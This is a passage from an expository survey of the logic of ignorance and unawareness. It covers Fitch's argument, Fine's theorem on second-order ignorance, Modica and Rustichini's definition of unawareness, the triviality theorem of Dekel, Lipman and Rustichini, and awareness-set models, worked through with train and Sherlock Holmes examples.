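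The list raises a different problem for epistemic logic, because the last three forms are all kinds of oblivion and can't be distinguished from Ben's suspended judgement using K alone. (To fix this, Kubyshkina and Petrolo also count someone as ignorant when she doesn't grasp a proposition's topic.) The results that follow concern Ip, which is true of Ella, although a defender of the new view would not call her ignorant.

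### "It is cancelled and I don't know it"

Recognised ignorance is consistent, as Ben's two worlds show. But there is a truth about his situation that he can't know, namely that the train is cancelled and he doesn't know it. Suppose he did know this:

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp), by supposition.
2. Kp, because whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves.
3. K¬Kp, for the same reason.
4. ¬Kp, from line 3, because only truths are known.

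Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. Frederic Fitch published this argument in 1963. It doesn't use positive or negative introspection, so it holds in T, S4 and S5.

The sentence can be true, and other people can know that it is. Littlejohn observes in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion* that "Agnes does not know that it is raining, but it is" is coherent. It becomes strange when the speaker adds that she doesn't know whether it is raining either. Ann can know that the train is cancelled and that Ben doesn't know it, and tomorrow Ben can know that it was cancelled today and that he didn't know. The contradiction arises only if the same person is both the one who knows and the one who is ignorant, at the same time.

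Fitch's argument also challenges the idea that every truth is knowable. Here K means "somebody knows at some time". If nobody ever knows some truth q, then "q, and nobody ever knows q" is also a truth. The argument shows that nobody can know this second truth, so not every truth is knowable. It follows that if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known by somebody at some time, which is much harder to believe than that every truth is knowable.

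Ben escapes the contradiction because Ip leaves open whether the train is cancelled. He knows that either p or ¬p is an unknown truth for him, but not which. An agent can't know of a specific p that it is an unknown truth for her. If p ∧ ¬Kp is true, she doesn't know it, so it is itself an unknown truth. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023) point out in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* that the same step applies at every higher level. With ignorance whether p, it first becomes impossible for the agent to know her own ignorance one level later.

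### Why nobody can know of her second-order ignorance

Fine proved that in S4 nobody can know that she is second-order ignorant, that is, ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. Suppose someone does know this at some world w, so that KIIp is true at w.

1. Only truths are known, so IIp is true at w. She therefore doesn't know at w that she is ignorant, and can't rule out some world t where she is not.
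2. At t she knows whether p. Say she knows p (the case of ¬p is the same).
3. By positive introspection she knows at t that she knows p. Hence she knows at t that she is not ignorant whether p.
4. So IIp is false at t.
5. But t is accessible from w, where she knows IIp, so IIp must be true at t. This is a contradiction.

For Carla, t is the world v, where her timetable is right. There she knows that the train is running and knows that she knows it, so she is not second-order ignorant. At w she can't rule out v, so she can't know that she is second-order ignorant.

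Fitch's argument gives a quicker proof. Unrecognised ignorance, Ip ∧ ¬KIp, has the form of an unknown truth, p ∧ ¬Kp, with Ip in place of p, so even in T nobody can know that she is in that state. In S4, unrecognised ignorance is equivalent to second-order ignorance, so nobody can know that she is second-order ignorant either.

Fine finds the result surprising because it seems easy to discover what one doesn't know. Carla could list everything she knows, check that neither "the train is cancelled" nor "the train is running" is on the list, and conclude that she is ignorant. But this works only if she knows that the list is complete. At v she would know everything she knows at w and more, including that the train is running. Since she can't rule out v, she can't rule out that her list is incomplete.

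It follows that all orders of ignorance from the second up are equivalent. If Carla is second-order ignorant, she doesn't know that she is, by the theorem, and she doesn't know that she isn't, because that is false. So she is ignorant whether she is second-order ignorant, which is third-order ignorance. The same argument with Ip in place of p shows that third-order ignorance implies fourth-order ignorance, and so on. Conversely, second-order ignorance requires first-order ignorance in S4, and by the same substitution the third order requires the second. That leaves three patterns: Ann is not ignorant at any order, Ben is ignorant at the first order only, and Carla is ignorant at every order.

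Suppose Carla suspects only that she is second-order ignorant about at least one of three trains. Fine's results imply that she can't know this either. If she knew it, it would be true in every world she can't rule out. If she is second-order ignorant about a train, then in some accessible world she knows whether it is running, and by positive introspection she still knows this in every world accessible from there. In those worlds, the claim must be true because of one of the other two trains. Repeating the step leads to a world where she knows whether each of the three trains is running, so the claim is false there. By transitivity, she can't rule out that world at the start, so she can't know the claim. She may still think it very likely, since the theorem is only about knowledge.

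Fine also shows that in S4, second-order ignorance is implied by every unknowable state that concerns only what someone knows about p, at any level, and not whether p is true. A person either knows p, knows ¬p, knows that she is ignorant, or is second-order ignorant. In each of the first three cases she knows which case she is in, and the case settles every further question about what she knows of her own knowledge of p. So she can know that she is in any state compatible with one of these cases, and an unknowable state must imply second-order ignorance. Ben can never know that "the train is cancelled and I don't know it", although this state doesn't imply second-order ignorance. The result doesn't cover it because it also concerns whether the train is cancelled.

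### What happens without positive introspection

Opponents of KK can reject the proof at step 3, which uses axiom 4. The tree example shows how this helps them. For now, let p be "the tree is at least 10 metres tall", and suppose again that Ann can't rule out heights within 1 metre of the true one. She is ignorant whether p when the tree is 9 or 10 metres tall. She is ignorant at each higher order when the heights she can't rule out include some at which she is ignorant at the order below and some at which she isn't.

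| Height in metres | First-order (Ip) | Second-order (IIp) | Third-order | Fourth-order | Knows of her second-order ignorance (KIIp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 11 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 12 | no | no | yes | yes | no |

If the tree is 9 metres tall, Ann can't rule out 8, 9 or 10 metres. She is second-order ignorant at all three heights, so she knows that she is. Roughly speaking, she can see that the tree is close to 10 metres, which is enough for her to know that she can't tell whether she is ignorant. The orders of ignorance also remain distinct, since at 9 metres she is ignorant at the first, second and fourth orders but not at the third.

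Fine proves that T allows every pattern of ignorance across orders, such as ignorance at all the even orders and none of the odd ones. In T, someone can also know of her second-order ignorance, know that she knows of it, and so on at every further level. An agent who doesn't always know that she knows something can therefore know things about her ignorance that a more introspective agent can't.

Rejecting axiom T does little to avoid the result. The proof still works if K stands for belief, provided that beliefs are consistent and anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it. Such a person can't believe that she is undecided whether she is undecided whether p. The new view of ignorance doesn't avoid the result either, because its defenders can read K as "truly believes", which satisfies axiom T by definition and axiom 4 if belief does.

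Fine compares second-order ignorance to a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape. Reflection cannot end such ignorance, but Carla can end hers by reading the departures board.

### How ignorance becomes second-order

Negative introspection would prevent second-order ignorance altogether, but it requires people always to know what they don't know. Aldini and colleagues look for less demanding conditions. They combine S4 for knowledge with a simple logic of belief, in which beliefs are consistent and people believe whatever they know. They then define three states:

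- Misbelieving p: Bp ∧ ¬p
- Doubting p: Bp ∧ p ∧ ¬Kp
- Agnosticism about p: ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p

Let p be "the 9:15 is cancelled" again. Carla misbelieves ¬p. Ella "doubts" p, a misleading term because she may be quite certain that p is true. Ben is agnostic, and so is Dev, who has no beliefs about the train at all. Anyone who doesn't know whether p is true is in one of these three states with respect to p or ¬p. If she isn't agnostic, she believes one of the two, and her belief is either false, or true but not knowledge.

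Nobody can know that she misbelieves p, because she would have to know ¬p, and so believe it, while also believing p. Nobody can know that she doubts p either, by Fitch's argument. But someone can know that she is in one of these two states. If Ella realises that her belief in p comes from her grudge, she knows that she believes p and that she doesn't know p, so she knows that she is either wrong about p or right without knowing it. Aldini and colleagues call such a person Socratic.

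Whether any of these states leads to second-order ignorance depends on what the person thinks about it. If Ben knows that he believes neither p nor ¬p, he can infer that he knows neither, because knowledge requires belief, so his ignorance stays at the first order. This isn't guaranteed if he is agnostic without knowing it. A Socratic person also avoids second-order ignorance. She knows that she believes p, so she knows that she doesn't believe ¬p, and therefore that she doesn't know ¬p. She also needs to know that she doesn't know p, but that is part of being Socratic, so much of this result is assumed from the start.

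Wrongly believing that one knows something produces second-order ignorance. Carla believes that she knows the train is running. Since her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe that she doesn't know it, and since knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. She is therefore ignorant without knowing that she is. The argument doesn't depend on whether the train is running. If Ella takes her prejudice for knowledge, she is second-order ignorant too, although she is right about the train.

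If an agent with negative introspection doesn't know p, she knows that she doesn't. For such agents, it can't be a general law that anyone who believes p also believes that she knows it. If it were, belief and knowledge would coincide, and these agents couldn't misbelieve or doubt anything.

### Defining unrecognised ignorance without K

The formula for unrecognised ignorance, Ip ∧ ¬KIp, contains K as well as I. Fan shows, with credit to Yanjing Wang, that I is enough. In every possible-worlds model,

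Ip ∧ ¬KIp ↔ Ip ∧ (IIp ∨ I(p → Ip)).

Suppose that the agent is ignorant whether p. If she doesn't know that she is ignorant, then IIp or I(p → Ip) is true. To see why, note that there is an accessible world where she is not ignorant. If she is ignorant at some other accessible world, IIp is true. Otherwise she is not ignorant at any accessible world, so p → Ip is false at the accessible worlds where p is true, and true at those where p is false. There are worlds of both kinds because she is ignorant whether p, so I(p → Ip) is true. Conversely, both IIp and I(p → Ip) require an accessible world where Ip is false, so if either is true, she doesn't know Ip.

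The part with p → Ip matters only without axiom T. With T, the actual world is accessible from itself, so she is ignorant in at least one accessible world, and IIp follows. The definition is still surprising because I is too weak to define K without assumptions about the accessibility relation.

Fan thinks this makes some of Fine's results trivial, along with the search for axioms for unrecognised ignorance, since one can translate the existing axioms for I. To avoid this, Fan gives the two operators different accessibility relations. The first determines whether the agent is ignorant whether p, and the second determines whether she knows *that* she is ignorant. The second contains all the arrows of the first and possibly more, because knowing *that* something is so is more demanding than knowing *whether* it is.

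Suppose someone has Ben's arrows between w and v for ignorance. For knowledge, she has the same arrows plus arrows from both worlds to a third, t, where she knows that the train is cancelled. At w she is ignorant whether p. Her ignorance is unrecognised because, by the stricter knowledge relation, she can't rule out t, where she isn't ignorant. But she is not second-order ignorant, because IIp uses only the ignorance relation, and she is ignorant at both w and v. Unrecognised ignorance therefore no longer implies second-order ignorance, even if both relations are reflexive and transitive. Most of Fine's other results still hold, including the collapse of the higher orders and the theorem that nobody knows of her second-order ignorance.

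With two relations, one can no longer define unrecognised ignorance from I, so it needs its own axioms. In Fan's basic system, one axiom makes unrecognised ignorance imply ignorance, and another specifies when ignorance is unrecognised. Where ignorance of some propositions implies ignorance of another, a rule excludes unrecognised ignorance of the latter if the agent recognises her ignorance of the former. Fan proves the system complete, meaning that it yields every formula valid in these models, and extends it to reflexive relations. Fan leaves a system for S4, the setting of Fine's theorem, for later work.

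The drawback is that "ignorant" and "doesn't know it" now use different standards of knowledge. That may suit someone who thinks of ignorance as a lack of true belief and of self-knowledge as something stricter. But when people say that Carla is ignorant and doesn't know it, they usually seem to use the same standard for both.

### Asserting what one cannot know

In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Carrara and colleagues accept that in S4 nobody can know of her own second-order ignorance, but argue that asserting it can still be justified. In their logic, an assertion is justified if there is a proof of its content. They use one operator for "it is proved that" and another, K, for "it is known that", each with its own accessibility relation. In their models, everything known is proved, but something may be proved without being known. So there can be a proof that p is true and that the agent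 doesn't know p, which justifies asserting p ∧ ¬Kp. Likewise, there can be a proof that she is ignorant whether p and doesn't know that she is, which justifies asserting her second-order ignorance.

They admit that it would be puzzling for one person to have the proof but lack the knowledge. They therefore distinguish an idealised subject who makes the assertion from the ordinary inquirer whose knowledge is in question. The proof need only exist, and perhaps nobody will ever know it.

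The train example illustrates this separation if we interpret K by Carla's arrows and the proof operator by Ann's. At w, Carla is ignorant whether p and doesn't know that she is. Ann's arrows lead only to w, so this is proved. The proof operator here works just like another person's knowledge.

Carrara and colleagues think that science needs assertions of this kind. For example, they argue that we don't know whether anything lies beyond the observable universe, and that we don't know that we don't know. But a scientist who can show that there is no evidence either way seems to know that she is ignorant, just as Ben does. They also call Fine's result an artefact of the formal system. It does depend on axiom 4, as the tree shows, but their own K satisfies axiom 4, so the theorem holds for it too. Ann can justifiably assert that Carla is ignorant and doesn't know that she is. If Carla learned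 this from Ann, she would know that she was ignorant, and the assertion would no longer be true.

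## Is oblivion the same as not knowing that one does not know?

Ann, Ben and Carla each have a set of arrows, but Dev, who has never heard of the 9:15, still has none. He doesn't know that the train is cancelled, and it would be odd to say that he *knows* that he doesn't know. The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) describe a similar case in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. A man planning a house has not foreseen that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one, and it seems absurd to say that he knows that he doesn't know about the rule. Perhaps, then, oblivion is not knowing that one doesn't know, and K is enough to define it.

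Economists care about such cases because people can't write contracts about events they haven't foreseen. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, contrasts unawareness with two more familiar kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, a decision maker can list what might happen and give each possibility a probability. Under ambiguity, she can list the possibilities but has trouble assigning probabilities to them. Under unawareness, some possibilities are missing from her list.

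Modica and Rustichini (1993), in *Unawareness*, built a formal theory on the idea. A person may be certain of something, because she knows it. She may be uncertain, which for them means that she doesn't know it but knows that she doesn't. Or she may be unaware of it. In that case she doesn't know it, doesn't know that she doesn't know it, and so on without end, because she doesn't have it in mind. Their definition uses only the first two levels. With A for "is aware of" and U for "is unaware of",

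Ap = Kp ∨ K¬Kp

Up = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp.

Schipper (2014) points out in *Awareness* that defining awareness of p as Kp ∨ K¬Kp makes awareness of everything equivalent to negative introspection, because the formula is equivalent to ¬Kp → K¬Kp. In S5, then, everyone is aware of everything. The definition needs a weaker logic, and S4 is the obvious one to try.

Let p again be "the 9:15 is cancelled". Ann is aware of p because she knows it. Ben and Carla are aware of it because they each know that they don't know it. But Carla doesn't know ¬p, that the train is running, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. By the definition, she is unaware that the train is running, even though she believes it is.

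Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, rejects the definition because of such cases. A potential investor thinks he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and fraudulently hiding its losses. By the definition, he is unaware of the firm's being profitable, although he has the idea in mind. He may well be unaware of something else, such as a sophisticated type of fraud that his checks couldn't detect. Holliday wants a theory that can represent him as aware of the idea that the firm is profitable but unaware of that type of fraud.

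With two further assumptions, the definition even rules out false belief. Suppose that anyone who believes something also believes that she knows it, and that nobody can believe something she is unaware of. If Carla falsely believes that the train is running, she doesn't know it, but she believes that she does, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. By the definition she is then unaware of it, so she can't believe it.

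### Symmetry leads back to S5

Modica and Rustichini would not accept someone who is aware of p but not of ¬p. They add an axiom of symmetry:

Ap ↔ A¬p.

If awareness means having something in mind, this is hard to deny, because anyone who can think of the train being cancelled can also think of it not being cancelled.

In 1994 they proved that S4 with the symmetry axiom is the same logic as S5. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini 1999) took this result as the starting point for later work. Symmetry holds trivially in S5 because everyone is aware of everything. The other half of the proof must show that symmetry makes everyone in S4 aware of everything. The steps here adapt a proof in *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness* (Tada 2024).

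1. Nobody can know Up. It is the conjunction of ¬Kp and "she doesn't know that ¬Kp", so it has the form of an unknown truth, and Fitch's argument applies.
2. Since ¬KUp is a law of the logic, the agent knows it. So K¬KUp is true, and by the definition she is aware of Up.
3. By symmetry she is also aware of the negation of Up, which is Ap. So either KAp or K¬KAp is true.
4. If KAp is true, so is Ap, by axiom T.
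5. Suppose that K¬KAp is true instead. By axiom 4, whoever is aware of p knows that she is, so if she doesn't know Ap, she is unaware of p. The agent can work this out, so she knows that she is unaware of p. Step 1 rules this out.
6. So Ap is true in every case. That is axiom 5.

Step 2 looks suspicious because the agent counts as aware of her own unawareness only by knowing a law of logic about it. Someone who had never thought of the train could hardly have thought about her own unawareness of it, but in S4 she knows every logical law, whatever it is about. Modica and Rustichini concluded that a theory with symmetry has to weaken the usual rules of inference, as their 1999 system does. Under the usual rules, someone who knows p also knows "p or q" for any q, so she is aware of everything if she knows one thing.

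The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to the concept of awareness itself. In Modica and Rustichini's theory, a person is aware of something if and only if she is aware of its negation, and also if and only if she is aware that it is possible. Everyone is aware that 1 = 1. It seems to follow that everyone is aware that 1 ≠ 1 is possible, but nobody is aware of that, because it isn't possible. Stalnaker concluded that the concept has no philosophical interest.

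Modica and Rustichini reply that the objection shifts between two senses of "possible". In their theory, something is possible for an agent if she doesn't know that it is false. Being aware that 1 ≠ 1 is "possible" then amounts to K¬K¬K(1 = 1), or knowing that one doesn't know that one doesn't know that 1 = 1. In S4, this is true of anyone who knows that 1 = 1. The objection takes "possible" to mean "not always false", and in that sense nobody is aware that 1 ≠ 1 is possible. To avoid the ambiguity, they suggest a second concept of awareness that excludes whatever is always false, with symmetry only for sentences that are neither always true nor always false.

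The reply removes the contradiction. One could add that the objection uses "aware that" in its everyday sense, in which people are aware only of truths, whereas people can have something false in mind. Stalnaker's point also led Modica and Rustichini to note that their definition is about knowledge. They left open how to define awareness for belief, which leaves Carla's case unresolved.

### Watson and the silent night

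Dekel and colleagues test the definition on an invented Sherlock Holmes story, which they adapt from the economist John Geanakoplos. In state a a man breaks in, the dog barks, and Watson realises that there is a human intruder. In state b a strange dog gets in, the cat howls, and Watson realises that too. In state c nobody gets in and the night is silent. Holmes would infer from the silence that there was no intruder. Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three states possible. If P(s) is the set of states that he considers possible at s, then

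P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {a, b, c}.

Drawn with arrows, this model is reflexive and transitive, so S4 applies. It isn't an S5 model, because there is an arrow from c to a but none from a to c.

The complement of an event E, written ¬E, is the set of states where E doesn't hold. Let {a} be the event that there is a human intruder. Watson knows this only at a, so he doesn't know it at b and c. At b he knows that the intruder is a dog, and this is the only state where he knows that he doesn't know {a}. So at c he doesn't know that there is a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know. Applying "doesn't know" repeatedly to {a} gives the sets {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, c} and so on. State c belongs to all of them, so at c Watson has no knowledge of {a} at any level.

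For {a, b}, the event that there is an intruder of some kind, the sets are {c}, {a, b, c}, ∅ (the empty set), {a, b, c} and so on. At c, Watson doesn't know that there is an intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, but he knows that he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. For {c}, the event that there is no intruder, his ignorance ends one level sooner. He doesn't know in any state that there is no intruder, so he always knows that he doesn't know it.

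Three candidates for a definition of unawareness therefore disagree about Watson at c:

| Candidate | {a}: a human intruder | {a, b}: some intruder | {c}: no intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised ignorance: ignorant whether E, without knowing it | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-level definition: ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E) | yes | yes | no |
| Not knowing at every level | yes | no | no |

The top row is the same throughout because at c Watson is ignorant whether each event holds, while at a and b he isn't. Since he can't rule out a or b, he can't know that he is ignorant.

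In S4, the bottom row requires checking only three levels, although it seems to require infinitely many. The fourth level always has the same truth value as the second, so the fifth has the same truth value as the third, and so on. The second level, ¬K¬Kp, is true when the agent can access a world where she knows p. The fourth is true when she can access a world where she knows that the second level is true.

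Suppose the second level is true at a world s, and let t be a world accessible from s where she knows p. By positive introspection, she also knows p at every world accessible from t. Each of those worlds is accessible from itself, so the second level is true at all of them. She therefore knows at t that the second level is true, which makes the fourth level true at s. Conversely, suppose the fourth level is true at s, and let t be a world accessible from s where she knows that the second level is true. Then the second level is true at t, so she knows p at some world accessible from t. By transitivity, that world is also accessible from s, so the second level is true at s.

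Dekel and colleagues, who include Rustichini, use the table to argue against Modica and Rustichini. By the two-level definition, Watson at c is unaware of {a, b} but aware of its complement {c}. This violates symmetry, so Modica and Rustichini would have to reject the model. If unawareness means not knowing at every level, symmetry holds in this model, since at c Watson is unaware only of {a}, {b} and their complements. Dekel and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to call him unaware of {a, b}. They admit that his third-level knowledge about {a, b} is odd, but still count it as knowledge. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 system avoids the disagreement because it takes symmetry as an axiom, and not knowing at the first two levels then implies not knowing at every level.

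### Leaving open is not the same as lacking the idea

All three candidates have a more basic problem. The formula ¬K¬Kp means that the agent's information leaves open that she knows p, not that she lacks the idea of p. Watson at c considers it possible that there is a human intruder, so he can hardly be oblivious of human intruders. It just hasn't occurred to him that the dog would have barked.

Not knowing at every level is a stronger condition, but it has the same problem. In S4 it means that the agent's information leaves open both that she knows p and that she knows she doesn't know p. Suppose a passenger, Farah, is convinced that she read the departures board this morning and will soon remember what it said about the 9:15, but she never looked at it. For all she can tell, she knows that the train is cancelled, or she knows that it is running. Her arrows are the same as Watson's at c,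 so she meets the condition both for "the train is cancelled" and for "the train is running", even though she is thinking hard about the train.

Conan Doyle's original story has a similar ambiguity. Holmes draws Inspector Gregory's attention to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, note that Gregory already had every concept he needed to think about this but wasn't attending to it. Someone who has no concept of a personal computer is unaware of falling computer prices in a different sense. The formula ¬K¬Kp doesn't distinguish these two people from each other or from Farah.

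### Three axioms that leave no unawareness

Dekel and colleagues therefore leave unawareness undefined and let U be any operator that satisfies three axioms. U assigns to each event E the set U(E) of states where the agent is unaware of E. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | Whoever is unaware of E doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't |
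| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | Whoever is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E |

Plausibility keeps half of Modica and Rustichini's definition. If someone is unaware of something, they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it, but the converse need not hold. Dekel and colleagues illustrate plausibility with a doctor who, fifty years earlier, was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she didn't foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, just as Dev does once someone asks him about the train.

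Their case for KU introspection is that if someone knew she was unaware of E, this knowledge would bring E to her mind, and she would no longer be unaware of it. Since what is known must be true, she can't know that she is unaware of E. She can still know that there is *something* she is unaware of, but not what it is. The case for AU introspection is similar, since a person can't think about her own unawareness of E without thinking about E.

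Each of the three earlier candidates violates one of these axioms in Watson's model. Unrecognised ignorance violates plausibility, because at c Watson is in that state about {c} but knows that he doesn't know {c}. It satisfies AU introspection, and it satisfies KU introspection by Fine's theorem that nobody in S4 knows of her own second-order ignorance. The other two candidates, the two-level definition and not knowing at every level, satisfy plausibility and KU introspection but violate AU introspection. Under both, U({a}) is {c} and U({c}) is empty, so at c Watson is unaware of {a} but aware of being unaware of it.

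No other choice of U does better. Let Ω be the set of all states, and let U and K satisfy the three axioms.

1. U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
2. UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
3. KU(E) is empty, by KU introspection, so its complement ¬KU(E) is Ω.
4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

So in any state where the agent is unaware of something, she doesn't know Ω, the event that holds in every state. This has unacceptable consequences under two common assumptions about knowledge.

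The first is necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. Then ¬K(Ω) is empty, so U(E) is also empty and the agent is never unaware of anything.

The second is monotonicity, which means that if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Every event F is contained in Ω, so K(F) ⊆ K(Ω). If the agent doesn't know Ω at some state, she doesn't know any F there either. An agent who is unaware of some event at a state therefore knows nothing at that state, so U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for all events E and F.

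Either assumption is enough for the theorem to hold, and every knowledge operator defined by arrows satisfies both. Standard possible-worlds models, with or without partitions, therefore cannot represent an agent like Dev, who is oblivious of one train but knows plenty about other things.

### Unawareness without necessitation

One way out is to give up necessitation, which has some appeal because nobody knows every logical truth. Tada keeps monotonicity, axiom T and positive introspection, and uses Modica and Rustichini's definition of unawareness. Chen, Ely and Luo had shown in 2012 that symmetry, AU introspection and negative introspection are equivalent under this definition if necessitation holds. Tada shows that symmetry and AU introspection are still equivalent without necessitation, but no longer imply negative introspection. Both can therefore hold while the agent is sometimes unaware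 of something.

To get from AU introspection to symmetry, Tada first shows that under these assumptions U(E) and UU(E) are the same set. Being aware of E is then the same as being aware of U(E). By the definition, A(U(E)) is the union of KU(E), which is empty, and K¬KU(E), which is K(Ω). So

A(E) = K(Ω) for every event E.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on E, so the agent is aware of E exactly where she is aware of ¬E, and symmetry holds. For the converse, Tada uses the fact that being aware of E is the same as being aware of being aware of E. By symmetry, being aware of A(E) is the same as being aware of its complement U(E), so being unaware of E is the same as being unaware of being unaware of E.

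This achieves little, because the equation also shows that at each state the agent is aware either of every event or of none. Tada's example has the same knowledge operator as Watson's model except that K(Ω) is {a, b}, and at c the agent is unaware of all eight events, including Ω. Tada illustrates this with someone who remembers that COVID-19 exists when she has a fever and forgets about it when she doesn't. But by monotonicity, an agent who doesn't know Ω knows nothing, so without a fever this person wouldn't even know that she has no fever, whereas Tada's description has her forget only one disease.

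Arrows of the usual kind cannot produce such an operator, as Tada acknowledges, because they always validate necessitation. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, avoids this by allowing states with no arrows and stipulating that the agent knows nothing there, but at those states the agent is again unaware of everything.

If one also gives up monotonicity, the three axioms allow more interesting agents. Dekel and colleagues construct an example with three states, a, b and c. At c, the agent is unaware of {c} and {a, b} but knows {a, c}. She is also aware of Ω at c but doesn't know it. They find this unacceptable because they think anyone who is aware of a proposition should at least know obvious tautologies about it, such as "if the train is cancelled, then it is cancelled". They call this principle weak necessitation. Since a tautology is true in every state,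 the principle can be written as ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω).

Weak necessitation is enough to bring back the problem. Suppose the agent is unaware of E at some state. By line 4 of the proof, she doesn't know Ω there. If she were aware of any event, she would know Ω by weak necessitation, so she is unaware of every event. By plausibility, she also knows no events.

### Which assumption is to blame?

Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to two assumptions about states. Under the first, which they call "real states", each proposition is either true or false in every state, but never both, and obvious tautologies are true. Under the second, "event sufficiency", if two propositions are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one of them knows both, and an agent who is aware of one is aware of both.

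By the first assumption, "my kettle is on or it isn't" and "the 9:15 is cancelled or it isn't" are both true in every state. Dev is aware of the sentence about his kettle and knows that it is true. By the second assumption, he is then also aware of the sentence about the train, even though he has never heard of that train.

Dekel and colleagues think giving up real states is at least as natural as giving up event sufficiency. In the standard model, a state is both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the agent's own. But if Dev has never thought of the 9:15, the sentence "the 9:15 is cancelled" should be neither true nor false in the states he considers. Later models of unawareness give up one assumption or the other.

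Fritz and Lederman think one can keep both. They accept the proof but point out that it requires the three axioms to hold at *every* state. A model may include states that don't represent any situation the modeller wants to describe. For example, someone modelling rational players who doubt one another's rationality needs states in which the players are irrational, even though she doesn't predict that they will be. Dekel and colleagues themselves propose adding states where ordinary logic fails, to describe what an agent has in mind. Fritz and Lederman ask why the axioms about unawareness should then hold in all states.

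They argue that KU introspection must fail at some state. Suppose someone is unaware of E at a real state. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of E. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E. In a possible-worlds model, this requires an accessible state where she knows that she is unaware of E, which KU introspection rules out.

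Fritz and Lederman prove their point with a model of three states, which can be adapted to Watson's arrows. In the adapted model, only c counts as real. At a and c, Watson is unaware of every event that contains a but not b, and he is aware of everything else. At c all three axioms hold and he is unaware of {a}. At a they do not all hold, because he knows that there is a human intruder, is unaware of it, and knows that he is unaware of it. It is hard to imagine being in such a state, but Fritz and Lederman reply that nobody has to, because the state is there only to determine what Watson knows at c. This reply will satisfy someone who wants correct predictions about Watson, but not someone who wants the states to be possibilities as he sees them.

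This version also violates symmetry, since at c Watson is unaware of {a} but aware of its complement. Restoring symmetry risks triviality, as Fritz and Lederman show with a theorem of their own. Suppose that, at even a single state, symmetry holds and an agent who is aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. Then an agent who is aware of one event at that state is aware of all events there. To see why, suppose she is aware of E. Since E = E ∩ Ω, she is aware of Ω, and by symmetry she is aware of ∅. For any event F, ∅ = ∅ ∩ F, so she is aware of F.

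Fritz and Lederman respond by denying the principle about conjunctions for some important kinds of awareness, and Holliday denies it for awareness of events in general. Someone may be aware of the event that two players will play a Nash equilibrium without having the broader concept of a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so "they will play a Nash equilibrium" and "they will play an equilibrium that is both Nash and correlated" describe the same event. The principle is plausible for sentences, because anyone who has the second sentence in mind must have the word "correlated" in mind. An event has no such parts, since the same set of states is the intersection of many different pairs of sets.

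## How can a logic describe someone who has never thought of a proposition?

Dev has never heard of the 9:15 but knows plenty about other things. By the triviality theorem, no standard possible-worlds model can describe him. Dekel and colleagues attributed this to two assumptions. The first, "real states", is that every sentence is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent who is aware of one is aware of the other. Most logics of awareness give up one of these assumptions.

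We can compare these logics by applying them all to the same example. Let p be "the 9:15 is cancelled" and q be "Dev's kettle is on", and suppose both are true. Dev is looking at his kettle, so a good model should represent him as knowing q and being oblivious of p.

### A list of what someone has in mind

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, wanted a logic for reasoners with limited powers, who don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. One of their proposals was that, roughly speaking, people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. In the full version of 1988, which Schipper describes in detail, each world of a possible-worlds model comes with an awareness set, a list of the formulas that the agent has in mind there. There are now three operators, where φ stands for any formula:

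- Lφ, implicit knowledge: φ is true at every accessible world.
- Aφ, awareness: φ is in the agent's awareness set.
- Kφ, explicit knowledge: Lφ ∧ Aφ.

So L is the operator that the arrows alone used to define, and K is now more demanding.

Dev's model has four worlds, one for each combination of p and q. He can see the kettle but has no information about the train, so his arrows connect worlds that agree about the kettle. At every world, his awareness set contains all formulas whose only atom, or basic proposition, is q. Since q is true at every world accessible from the actual one and is in his awareness set, he explicitly knows that the kettle is on.

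Dev doesn't know p, even implicitly, because p is false at one of the accessible worlds. The formula ¬Kp is true at all four worlds, so L¬Kp is true, and he implicitly knows that he doesn't know p. But ¬Kp contains the atom p, so it isn't in his awareness set, and K¬Kp is false. Dev therefore satisfies ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp, Modica and Rustichini's two-level definition of unawareness. Ben also lacks information about the train, but he is aware of p. For him L¬Kp and A¬Kp are both true, so he explicitly knows that he doesn't know p.

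This model has real states, since every sentence is true or false at each world, but it violates event sufficiency. "The kettle is on or it isn't" and "the 9:15 is cancelled or it isn't" are true at the same four worlds, but Dev is aware only of the sentence about the kettle.

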